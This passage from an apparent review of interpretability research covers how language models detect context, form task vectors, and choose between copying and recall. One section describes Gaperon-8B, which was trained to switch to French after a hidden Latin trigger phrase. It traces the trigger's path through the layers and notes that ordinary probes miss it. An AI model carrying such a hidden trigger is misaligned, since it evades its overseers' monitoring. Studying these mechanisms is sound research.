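The neuron matters both because it directly raises the probability of frequent German tokens and because it enables the sequence neurons. Disabling it more than doubled the loss on 189 three-token sequences, almost entirely through its effect on the sequence neurons. Quirke and colleagues chose these sequences because they depend on the neuron in this way, so the doubling shows that the gate exists but not how much of German text relies on it.

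They also checked candidate sequences after a string of 20 tokens drawn at random from the most frequent German tokens. Such a string is meaningless but recognisably German, which suggests that the gate needs little more than a collection of German words.

### How the gate formed in training

The developers of Pythia saved checkpoints throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could trace when each part of the model appeared. Around the tenth checkpoint, the model learned both to predict the German sequences and to detect German. At some point in training, 229 neurons became good German detectors. Most lost the ability within a few more checkpoints, and disabling them had no noticeable effect.

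Before about the thirtieth copy, disabling the German neuron made almost no difference to the model's predictions of the sequences, although the neuron already identified German accurately. The predictions came to depend on the neuron gradually over the rest of training, but they barely improved.

The model had completed the same sequences without the gate, so the gate wasn't necessary for the task. Quirke and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it reduces interference. A small model has far more sequences to recognise than neurons, so each neuron has to help recognise several, and unrelated text can partly activate it. A German gate would stop English text from activating these neurons.

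### How far back the early layers look

GPT-2's summary heads cover a wide stretch of text, but early layers in general seem to favour nearby tokens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by cutting long prompts down to their last five tokens and comparing the final token's residual stream with its residual stream in the full prompt. If a layer uses only nearby text, the two should be nearly identical. The team subtracted the average state and then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

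The similarity was much higher in early layers and fell gradually until about layer 10. But even in the early layers it was below 1, and a ten-token excerpt usually didn't bring it close to 1. The team calls this a soft specialisation. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) also reports limited sensitivity to context in early layers and more in later ones.

The type of token made a large difference. Fragments of words depended almost entirely on the last few tokens, probably because the model has to assemble the word before it can do much else. Punctuation and common words depended on more distant text from the first layer on. The common words included "the", the token at which Gibson measured the summary heads, so the two results are compatible. However, the dialect signal may be weaker at the end of a half-finished word than at "the".

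An early choice can thus draw on distant text, but only through a rough summary of it. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 tokens gives each one a weight of 0.2%, so a single instruction at the start of the prompt hardly changes the sum, though hundreds of British spellings add up to a strong signal. The sum also loses nearly all word order, so it would be almost the same for "translate from French to English" and "translate from English to French". To distinguish tasks like these, a model needs more specific information, such as the task vectors that later heads build from the prompt.

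It is less clear that early layers specialise in nearby text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B attend in passages from novels. About 60% of the attention went to "sinks", tokens such as the start-of-text marker that a head attends to when it has nothing to contribute. In every group of layers, early or late, between 48% and 57% of the remaining attention went to the current token and the 64 before it.

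Dependence on distant tokens will grow with depth even if each layer reads a similar mix of near and far text, because each layer adds to what earlier ones have gathered. Google DeepMind's team considered a related explanation, that the current token dominates the early stream. They rejected it because, even after the first layer, a five-token excerpt matched the full prompt much better than the current token alone did. That result shows that nearby tokens matter early, but a similar mix at every layer would also produce it.

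In Mistral, sinks took 84% of the attention at layer 2, counting from 0, so most heads there contributed little. Heads that found an earlier occurrence of the current word and copied what followed it were concentrated in layers 15 to 22 of 32. Oskin found that these heads helped predict the next token, while heads that read nearby text mostly gathered information. Precise retrieval from distant text therefore seems to happen much later than a blurred summary could.

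### Evidence from larger models

The direct evidence for context-summary heads comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. The analysis is hard to extend to most current models because they encode position by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding a vector. With rotation, a head's preference for one token over another can change with position, so its attention no longer splits neatly into two factors. Gibson took a preliminary look at Pythia, which uses rotation, and could not rule out this problem.

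Broad attention alone wouldn't show that a head summarises the context. Nearly all of Mistral's heads spread their attention over several kinds of target, but 17% of the attention outside the sinks went to distant function words, which Oskin argues act mainly as anchors and carry no useful content. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined several heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and described no context-summary head. One early head did three unrelated jobs: joining the parts of split years, joining the parts of long words and tracking line width. These few case studies give little evidence about how common summary heads are, but they show that one job may be only part of what a head does.

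Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer indirect support at larger scale. They averaged how much each head attends from one type of token to another over a large body of text. With these averages and the model's weights, they could predict how each token's average state changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Much of attention's average effect therefore depends on token identity alone, as Gibson's formula assumes. But averaging removes the differences between texts that a summary head has to detect.

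Individual context neurons matter less as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues found that switching off one French neuron in Pythia 70M raised the loss on French text by 8%, while switching off one neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter version raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons, against 12,000 in the smaller one, and can spread the same function across more of them.

Switching off whole groups of neurons still has large effects. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, they ranked neurons by the share of their activity that occurred in that kind of text, then switched off the top 2%. In Mistral 7B, switching off the Chinese group raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats more than switching off random neurons did, which makes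 the correct token about 5,000 times less probable on average. English text was almost unaffected.

Academic subjects had no such groups. A probe could tell subjects such as biomedicine and the humanities apart with more than 85% accuracy, even though none of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one subject. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, in which Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, whereas biology and physics questions share most of theirs.

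These experiments don't establish an early gate either. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, and neurons that only output Chinese words would also be indispensable for Chinese text. The results for individual programming languages are weaker still. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the neurons specific to a single programming language had little effect in CodeLlama 7B. However, the study selected neurons by how often they were active, which can miss neurons that are essential to the model's performance.

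Some interventions change the output language but leave the content intact, which looks more like a switch. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), switching off 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B sometimes made it answer an Italian question in English, or a Japanese one in Chinese, and the answer still fitted the question. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, connect such a switch to the early layers. They trained small multilingual models (68 and 177 million parameters) and broke their MLP activity into simpler features. Features in the last layers were active on most tokens of one language, and they received the language's identity almost directly from early features and from the tokens themselves. Replacing one language's late features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, though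 a complete switch usually required further changes. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same general pattern across layers, with language-specific features mainly in the early and late layers.

The clearest path from an early summary to a late effect in a larger model is artificial. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, which its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a specific three-word Latin phrase. Heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 combine information from the phrase's nine tokens at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

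As in GPT-2's summary, word order hardly matters. The phrase worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six word orders, and 70% of the time when fully reversed. The order of the tokens inside each word did matter, so the model seems to combine tokens into words first and then add the words together. The MLP in the last layer supplied about 62% of the push towards French. Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP between the two stages that built on the signal.

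The three senses of commitment do not coincide in this model. After about layer 7, copying the state at the last position into a run with a corrupted phrase restored most of the switch to French, so the state was sufficient. Corrupting that position at any layer prevented the switch, so it was still reversible, although the corruption also damaged the model's other abilities. For much of the middle and later layers, a probe trained on ordinary French and English classified the state as English. A probe trained on runs with the Latin phrase might have detected the coming switch, but its designer would have needed to know about the phrase.

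## How the task is identified from the prompt

Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model usually continues with "slow". Given "hot → warm, big → large, fast →", it continues with "quick". Both prompts end with the same query, "fast →", and neither contains an instruction, so the model has to infer from the examples whether to give opposites or synonyms. It does this within one forward pass, without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. The rough summaries that early attention heads write would be nearly the same for both lists.

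Few-shot prompts are useful for studying how a model selects a task, because an experimenter can change the task by changing the examples while keeping the same query. Changing only the query changes the answer but not the task.

### Task vectors and function vectors

Two papers published in 2023 introduced the idea that a model condenses the examples into one reusable state. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson ran a model on a few examples followed by a dummy query, such as "tall →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a given layer. They then ran the model on "fast →" with no examples and replaced the state at the arrow, in the same layer, with the saved one. If the model answers "slow", the saved state contained the task and not the answer, because it came from a run on a different word.

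Insertion worked best at intermediate layers. Early-layer states don't yet contain what the examples have in common, and late-layer states already contain "short", the answer to the dummy query. The late patch in the invented capital-city example carried over "London" in the same way.

Todd, Li and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of attention heads. For each head, they averaged the output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then inserted these averages, one head at a time, into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much each raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the most effective heads. They added it to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream, which preserved the information about the query. Adding the vector had a strong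 effect in early and middle layers and a weaker one in later layers.

Both methods show that a state is sufficient for the task, but neither shows when the model formed it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) object in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* that researchers take such vectors from different components and choose the layer mainly by what works. Later components can use the vector at a layer chosen this way, but the model itself may not produce the vector until well after that layer.

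A task vector seems to hold only what the model needs for the next token, rather than the whole task. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) discusses prompts that combine two tasks, such as "France, big → Paris, small". A task vector from this kind of prompt can make the model produce the right capital, but not the antonym that should follow it.

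### Hiding the examples from a given layer on

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) cut off a model's access to the examples in its prompt partway through the layers and checked whether it could still translate between English and French. Each prompt contained five example translations, with source and translation marked only by "Q:" and "A:", so the format didn't reveal the task.

Their method, layer-from context masking, changes the attention scores:

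score_ij = q_i · k_j + m_j, where m_j = −∞ if token j belongs to the hidden context, and 0 otherwise

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key at positions i and j, and the formula omits the usual scaling. A score of −∞ gives a weight of zero, so no head can attend to the masked tokens. Sia and colleagues applied the mask from a given layer upward and repeated the experiment for each possible starting layer. From the starting layer on, any task information available to the model must already be in the states of the remaining tokens.

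The translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the mask hid the examples starting in the first layers, the score stayed near zero. Around the middle of the network, starting the mask one layer later could add more than 20 points. Beyond a certain layer, starting it later no longer improved the score, so the examples were no longer needed.

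| Model | Layers | Score levels off at about | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | 25 | 78% |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | 15–20 | 50–67% |
| Llama 7B, into English | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Llama 7B, into French | 32 | 18 | 56% |

The chat version of Llama 7B levelled off at the same layers as the base model. Sia and colleagues also give a range of layers 13 to 15 for the Llama models overall, so these figures, which are read from a curve, could be off by a few layers.

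Masking tests selection more directly than a lens, which shows only tokens, because the mask removes the source of the task and leaves the sentence to be translated in view. In a control experiment, Sia and colleagues hid the source sentence as well, and GPT-Neo and the Llama models never matched their normal scores, however late the mask began. So at layer 18, Llama no longer needed the examples but still needed the sentence it had to translate.

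The mask leaves the model's own output visible, and one French word is enough to reveal the target language. A score for a whole translation is therefore weaker evidence of the depth at which the model selects the task than a score for the first word would be. Scores for translation into English probably level off earlier because the training data is mostly English, and a model that tends to write English anyway needs less evidence from the prompt.

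GPT-Neo and BLOOM scored almost zero when given an instruction to translate but no examples. But when the mask hid the examples and left the instruction visible, they reached their normal scores at an earlier layer than without the instruction. So the layer at which the models no longer need the examples depends on what else in the prompt they can attend to.

In a second experiment, Sia and colleagues switched off all attention in one layer at a time. Llama's translations into French worsened most at layers 15 to 18, just before or around the point where the model no longer needed the examples. GPT-Neo was most affected at layers 10 to 15, long before its score levelled off at layer 25. Its largest gains from the examples also came in that earlier range, so the plateau may mark the end of a long transfer that was mostly complete by mid-depth.

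If Llama can ignore the examples from layer 14 onward, it doesn't need to process them in the remaining 18 layers. Sia and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation by 45% for a prompt with five examples.

### Recognising the labels and choosing among them

Unlike translation, which has an open-ended set of answers, a classification prompt has a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative" in a list of film reviews. The model has to answer with one of the labels and pick the right one. Yang and colleagues call the first requirement task recognition and the second task learning, terms from earlier experiments that altered the examples. They looked for attention heads that contribute to each.

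Let a be a head's output at the last token, u_y the unembedding's row for the correct label y, and P the projection onto the space that the rows of all the labels span. The two scores are

recognition = ‖P a‖

learning = average over wrong labels y′ of a · (u_y − u_y′), divided by ‖P a‖

Suppose two labels have perpendicular rows of length 1. A head that adds 3 to each label's score gets 4.2 for recognition and 0 for learning. A head that adds 1 to the correct label's score and subtracts 1 from the wrong label's score gets 1.4 for both.

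Yang and colleagues replaced or removed the contribution of the top 3% of heads on each score, testing six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven datasets. In Llama 3 8B, nearly all answers were normally valid labels, but only about 20% were without the recognition heads. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% while the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a label, but often the wrong one. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing the learning heads made almost no difference.

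Surprisingly, the recognition heads were deeper than the learning heads in all six models. In Llama 3 8B, the learning heads were at layer 16.9 of 32 on average and the recognition heads at layer 26.2. Yang and colleagues also compared the tokens' scores at each layer. The correct label scored higher than the wrong ones after only a few layers, but the labels as a group scored far below unrelated words until much later.

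The result is compatible with the view that a model settles the task first and the answer second, even though, taken literally, it has the model deciding between "positive" and "negative" before recognising that it should label sentiment. Both scores measure a head's direct effect on the output words, so a head that detected the task at layer 8 and passed the information to other heads would score close to zero on both. "Recognition" here means promoting the label words over the rest of the vocabulary, which a model could do long after later components had begun to work on the right task.

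The correct label may take an early lead even if the model has not identified the task. The learning heads attend mostly to the query, and an enthusiastic review could favour "positive" over "negative" in any prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measured how much such associations contribute by giving three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters the same prompts twice, once with meaningful labels and once with those labels swapped. Without the swap, the correct label led by 4.9 to 5.4 nats. Nearly half of that lead came from the meanings of the label words, and the rest came from following the examples.

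The layer-by-layer scores also come from the logit lens, which is known to be weak in early layers. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues had found what looks like the opposite order, in which the valid options rose together before the model ranked them. The two findings are compatible if the correct label has a small average lead while both labels still rank below hundreds of other words.

"Task first, answer second" holds as a claim about where information goes, which the masking experiment supports for translation, but not as one about the order in which tokens overtake each other. Dating task selection by when the valid labels take the lead would place it far too late.

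Steering gives another reason to separate these depths. Yang and colleagues summed the average outputs of the recognition heads, as in a function vector, and added the result to prompts without examples. This restored Llama 3 8B's accuracy to roughly its level with examples. They added the vector at layer 16, although the heads it came from were mostly around layer 26. Later layers could evidently use the signal about ten layers before the model normally produces it.

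Whether the recognition heads or the learning heads make the better vector depends on the task. When the model had to write a short film review, the vector from the learning heads worked better. In one sample, Llama 3 8B just repeated the instruction with the recognition vector but praised the film with the learning vector.

### Weighing several tasks at once

So far, "the task" has been something that a state either contains or lacks. Yan and colleagues argue that a state can hold several candidate tasks in different proportions. They define a task vector as a centred class mean:

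θ_k = lim (t→∞) of ( E[h_t | task k] − E[h_t] )

Here h_t is the residual stream at position t in one fixed layer, and E stands for the average over many sequences. The vector θ_k is therefore the average state on long prompts for task k, minus the average state over all tasks. On a shorter prompt, the state should be approximately

h_t ≈ average state + Σ_k β_k θ_k + a vector for the current token

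with weights β_k that are never negative and add up to 1. Yan and colleagues proposed that these weights follow the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each task given the prompt so far.

For example, a coin might be either A, which lands heads three times out of four, or B, which lands heads one time out of four, with both equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of A by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. With two equally likely tasks, θ_B is the negative of θ_A, so the weighted sum always lies on one line.

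| Tosses so far | Odds, A to B | Weights, A and B | Task part of the state | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| H | 3 to 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 θ_A | 0.63 |
| HH | 9 to 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80 θ_A | 0.70 |
| HHT | 3 to 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 θ_A | 0.63 |
| HHTHH | 27 to 1 | 0.96, 0.04 | 0.93 θ_A | 0.73 |

The prediction is a weighted average over both coins. After two heads, it is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. The model never has to select one coin and discard the other, and a tail can undo part of the shift towards A. The rows of the table are successive positions in the text, not successive layers. A single layer can hold an undecided state at one token and a nearly settled one a few tokens later.

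To test the proposal, Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences for which they could calculate the exact posterior. One model was trained on rolls of three biased dice, and another on three Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. A third was trained to infer the coefficients of a linear equation from examples. In all three, the measured weights stayed close to the posterior as the sequence grew.

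They also replaced the task part of the state with randomly chosen mixtures. The outputs moved towards the predictions for those mixtures, with the average divergence falling from 0.11 to 0.03 nats for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When they swapped the vectors of two tasks before mixing, the divergence stayed at 0.14, so the individual vectors mattered and not just the plane they lie in. Under certain conditions, two more transformer blocks are provably enough to turn such a state into the correct Bayesian prediction, though this doesn't show that trained models do it in two layers.

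Not every task has such a summary. When Yan and colleagues hid a string of nested brackets among random symbols, the states depended on the whole history of brackets, so there was no task vector in their sense. The string and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation at points where a bracket had to match a distant one.

For pretrained models, the evidence is observational. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 word tasks with 20 examples each. At every layer, they measured the share of a state's squared distance from the average that the task vectors could explain. This share rose through the early layers, peaked at 41–71% of the depth and then declined. The peak was at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

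After one example, the task with the largest weight at the peak layer was the correct one of five no more often than expected by chance. After four examples, it was correct at least 97% of the time in every model. Unnatural variants, such as writing a word twice or spelling the answer backwards, mostly produced states outside the space of the task vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the states for natural and unnatural tasks overlapped, and even ordinary prose appeared to fit the task vectors fairly well, because the model's states share a large common component.

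The mid-depth band agrees with the layers where task vectors work best and where Llama stops needing its translation examples. But the band marks where the task makes up the largest share of the state, and the model may identify the task elsewhere. That share would fall in later layers even if the task information stayed intact, because the answer to the particular query takes up more of the state there. The model may also fail to perform a task that can be read from its state. In Llama 3 8B, the task could always be identified from the weights after 20 examples, yet the model's median accuracy on the first token of the answer was 8%. That accuracy is low enough to raise doubts about the scoring, but it was measured on the same prompts as the weights.

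Some tasks are readable much earlier. Yan and colleagues also wrote prompts that listed statements by one of three personas, such as someone interested in science, and asked for another statement. At layer 6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the weight on the right persona rose from 0.33 with no statements to about 0.95 with 128. A similar pattern was visible at layer 1 in Qwen2.5-7B. The order of the statements doesn't matter, so a broad average of the text is enough to identify the persona, much as GPT-2's context-summary heads identify a dialect. Identifying how the words in a pair are related takes more layers.

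### Different routes for memorised and new tasks

A posterior over known tasks doesn't help with a task that wasn't in the training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that small models use a different circuit for such tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten symbols, then tested them on those chains and on new ones.

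A model can predict the next symbol by identifying which of the K chains generated the sequence and retrieving that chain's probabilities from its weights, or by counting what has followed the current symbol so far. Retrieval needs less text but works only for memorised chains, while counting also works for new ones.

Both circuits begin in the same way, with the first attention layer bringing over the previous symbol, so that each position holds a pair. They diverge in the second:

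- For memorised chains, the first MLP turns each pair into a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The average, φ = (1/n) · Σ λ(s_(i−1), s_i), is a task vector. The second MLP combines it with the current symbol to produce the prediction.
- For new chains, the second attention layer is an induction head. It searches for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what came next.

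When Gibson and colleagues copied φ from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the model predicted according to chain B. The patch left A's current symbol unchanged, so it transferred the task rather than the answer.

The number of chains and the length of training determined which circuit a model had. Models memorised with fewer than about 94 chains and developed the induction head with more, but between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, long training replaced the induction head with memorisation. The boundary at 94 depended on how quickly models learned each circuit. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorisation by supplying the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold.

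Training determined which route these models used. A single network can also contain both routes and use them on different prompts, as Yan and colleagues showed with small transformers. Three common tasks made up 90% of the transformers' training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks made up the other 10%. When there were many rare tasks, the states for entirely new tasks moved into directions nearly perpendicular to the task vectors of the three common ones.

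In the dice model, removing the task-vector directions eliminated all of the model's gain from context on common tasks, but only 12% of its gain on new tasks. Removing the perpendicular directions eliminated 96% of the gain on new tasks and 4% on common ones. The effects were selective in the middle layers but not in the last ones, where both routes share the signal for the next token. This is good causal evidence of separate routes, but the study includes no comparable intervention on a pretrained model.

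### A lookup in the prompt

Gao and Gao traced how pretrained models handle a mapping they can't have memorised. Their prompts listed short sentences, each followed by an invented label, for example "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ended with an unlabelled sentence. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, focusing on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The layer numbers below start at 0.

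In layers 10 to 23, about twenty heads read the sentence before each label and write its class, such as "unpleasant", into the label token's residual stream. At the last token of the prompt, two heads in layers 22 and 23 supply much of the information about the new sentence's class. Heads in the upper layers, mainly 21 to 29, compare that class with the ones stored at the label tokens and copy the labels that match. Another group of heads in layers 30 to 35 reads the result and raises the answer's score.

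Gao and Gao separated the stored class from the stored label by swapping parts of the prompt. When they exchanged the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout, the effect passed through the values at the label tokens, which attention heads copy. When they replaced an example's sentence with one of the other class, the effect passed through the keys, which heads match against. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length made almost no difference, so the model used little about each example sentence besides its class.

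Another signal controls whether the lookup happens. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect whether a label has appeared before, and heads in layers 20 to 23 collect this information at the last token. If no label repeats, the heads that would copy a label attend mostly to the first token instead, as with the attention sinks in Mistral. On such prompts, adding the direction that represents repetition made the model more likely to answer with a matching label.

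This is selection in the full sense because it determines whether the model uses the examples, but not which label it gives. It also links an early detection to a late effect, though incompletely. Removing the sixteen heads eliminated only about half of the difference in the signal, and in SmolLM3 and Llama the change in the signal did not change the answer as expected.

Training seems to produce this control only when it is useful. Gao and Gao trained a four-layer model on a similar task, and no such signal formed as long as using the examples always helped. When they made the answer unpredictable on prompts without repeated labels, the signal appeared in all four runs that learned the task.

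There is no comparable target in the early layers at the last token. Gao and Gao disabled each of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19 of Qwen3-4B at that token, one at a time. Disabling only one of them lowered the correct label's lead by more than 0.03 nats, and 636 changed it by less than 0.02. When the labels were rare words, disabling nearly all of the heads together lowered the lead of 1.1 nats by about 0.3. Gao and Gao describe the heads' combined contribution as the sum of some six hundred effects of a few thousandths of a nat each.

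No individual head at the last token selects the task in the first 56% of the layers. This result covers only the last token. At other tokens, the heads that detect repeated labels and some of the heads that write the classes work in these same early layers.

The lookup may also explain why selection happens at such different depths in different experiments. A model that can already translate needs the examples only to identify the task, and a vector can carry that information to later layers. The link between "foo" and pleasant events is only in the prompt, and the heads that retrieve it are mostly past 58% of the depth. Hiding the examples from the middle layers onward should therefore hurt performance far more with invented labels than with translation in the same model, but Sia and colleagues tested the mask only on translation.

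## Choosing between recalling, copying and declining to answer

A list of worked examples usually points to one task, but other prompts activate two mechanisms at once, either of which could supply the next token. For example, a false statement gives the model both a word to copy and a fact to recall. A model can finish a familiar slogan by reciting it or by drawing on what the words mean. A question about an obscure athlete may lead to an answer or to "I don't know". One component might choose the mechanism in advance, or both mechanisms might run and compete.

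### Competing heads

In the capital-city experiments, Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each attention head raises the memorised city's score relative to the copied city's, or the reverse. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, they identified a memory head in layer 15 and a copying head in layer 19. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7, which reverses its effect, cut memorised answers from 43% to 4% and raised copied answers by 60 percentage points across nearly 63,000 prompts. Increasing memorised answers was much harder, and amplifying the memory head raised them only to 50%.

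This head's weights mostly promote geographical words, and on facts from other fields the same scaling reduced both remembered and copied answers, so the head doesn't switch between memory and context. It seems to be one source of remembered geography, and without it the model usually gives the copied city. The order of the heads also doesn't suggest that the model chooses between recalling and copying beforehand. In Pythia-2.8B both heads are in layer 17, and in GPT2-XL the copying head (layer 25) comes before the memory head (layer 35).

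The outcome also depends on how well the model has learned the fact. Models recalled the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and larger models recalled it more often overall. Competition between contributions of different sizes would produce this pattern, but a switch that responds to familiarity could too.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) used a wider range of facts, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small copied the false answer 96% of the time. Measured with the logit lens, both answers' scores rose steadily through the 12 layers, and the copied answer scored clearly higher only after the fifth. Attention heads contributed more to this difference than the MLPs did.

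Two heads in the last two layers favoured the true answer, mainly by attending to "Google" in the prompt and lowering its score. They barely promoted "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

GPT-2 Small seems to choose between answers gradually. The stronger answer can be detected from about the middle of the model, but changing two attention heads near the output still reversed the choice in almost half of the prompts.

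### What newer models and other prompts change

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced most of these results but found problems with the prompts. More than half of the prompts in the GPT-2 set were about vehicles or computers and named products such as the "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can get the true maker of these products from the name, so the test may partly measure which of two words in the prompt the model picks, rather than whether it recalls a fact or copies. On prompts outside these subjects and a small internet category, the model usually still favored the false answer over the true one after the change to the two heads.

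Changing the prompt's wording had about as much effect as the intervention. Rephrasing the second sentence as a question raised GPT-2 Small's rate of true answers from 5% to about 50%. Repeating the original sentence had evidently encouraged the model to repeat its ending too. The effect of the opening phrase had little to do with its meaning, since "Fact Check" led to slightly more copying than "Redefine".

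In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues saw practically no effect on either answer in the first 15 layers, and individual attention and MLP blocks contributed little until about layer 23 of 32. The heads were also less specialised. Switching off the strongest copying head, or amplifying two heads that favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

The competition in the late layers matches what Fouilhé and colleagues found for capital cities. But both studies used the logit lens, which would miss a signal that only selects the source of the answer. Llama 3.1 8B has such a signal, in layers where the logit lens shows almost nothing.

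### A control dimension in the middle layers

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* adds an instruction to the prompt to separate the source of the answer from the answer itself. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. The two versions of a prompt differ only in this instruction. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it followed both instructions reliably.

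The model's score is its pair accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly under both instructions. A model that ignored the instruction would score zero, because it would give the same answer both times.

To find where the instruction takes effect, they saved the attention layers' outputs at the last token under one instruction and inserted them into a run with the other. Starting from the bottom of the network, they patched more and more layers until the saved run's answer became highly probable at some depth. Then they removed layers from the start of the range for as long as the effect remained. If later layers suppressed the answer again, they added those layers to the patch.

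Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the output between "London" and "Paris" in either direction. These layers could have held either the instruction or the answer, but when the patch made the model use the context, the context's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. The patch had therefore transferred the choice of source well before the model had the word in a usable form.

Further patches varied the answer while keeping the instruction fixed. Attention brought in the memorised answer mainly in layers 13 to 18, and the copied answer from about layer 24. Layer 24 was involved in both cases and could suppress a memorised answer that had already appeared. The model therefore begins recalling before it has finished selecting a source, while the instruction is still taking effect, and layer 24 seems to use the result.

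The next step was to find the direction in the residual stream that carries the choice. Let h_s and h_t be the states after layer 16 under the two instructions, and u a vector of length 1. The researchers replaced h_t with

h_t − (u · h_t)u + (u · h_s)u

This replaces the part of h_t that lies along u with the corresponding part of h_s and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. The direction u was then adjusted, without changing the model, to maximise the probability of the answer from the other run.

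Once they had u, they no longer needed a second run. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the component along u to a fixed value c:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

For Llama, setting the component to c = 6 selects the context, and setting it to c = −6 selects memory. If a state's component is 4, changing it to −6 moves the state 10 units along one direction and leaves its components in the thousands of perpendicular directions unchanged.

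In the fine-tuned model, steering along this direction gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction also worked in the ordinary instruct model, which wasn't trained on the task. Its pair accuracy reached 73% without examples, far higher than with written instructions. In the base model, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, steering worked well when the prompt contained ten examples but scored 0% without them. So steering can select a source only if the rest of the model can do the task.

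An optimised direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use it. Two results make it more likely that Llama does normally use u. The direction transfers to models without the fine-tuning, and the versions of Llama that followed the written instructions better also had more clearly separated values along u, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers found similarly effective directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

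The choice can be read along u at layer 16, halfway through the network, and changing the value there is enough to switch the source. The experiments don't show that the choice is irreversible at that depth, and they used prompts with explicit instructions. When a prompt merely contains a false statement, the value along u may stay intermediate, with the outcome depending on the strength of the two answers.

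"Switch" therefore describes the middle layers well when the instruction is clear, while "contest" fits what happens later. The two can be parts of one process, in which the value along u favours one source and later heads add or suppress particular answers. This would also explain why scaling one memory head had such uneven results, since it changes one contributor but not the choice of source.

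### Heads for the prompt and heads for stored facts

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) identified the attention heads involved in copying and in recall in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their method starts from the answer's score and distributes it backwards among the components that contributed to it. For each head, they compared its average contribution when the model copied a false answer from a passage with its average contribution when the model answered correctly from memory. They labelled the 100 heads that most favoured copying "in-context" and the 100 that most favoured recall "parametric".

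Removing all 100 heads in either group from Llama reduced performance in the setting where that group should matter by 44% to 69%, depending on the test. Removing random heads barely changed performance. Removing the parametric heads slightly increased the copying of false answers, as expected if the two groups compete.

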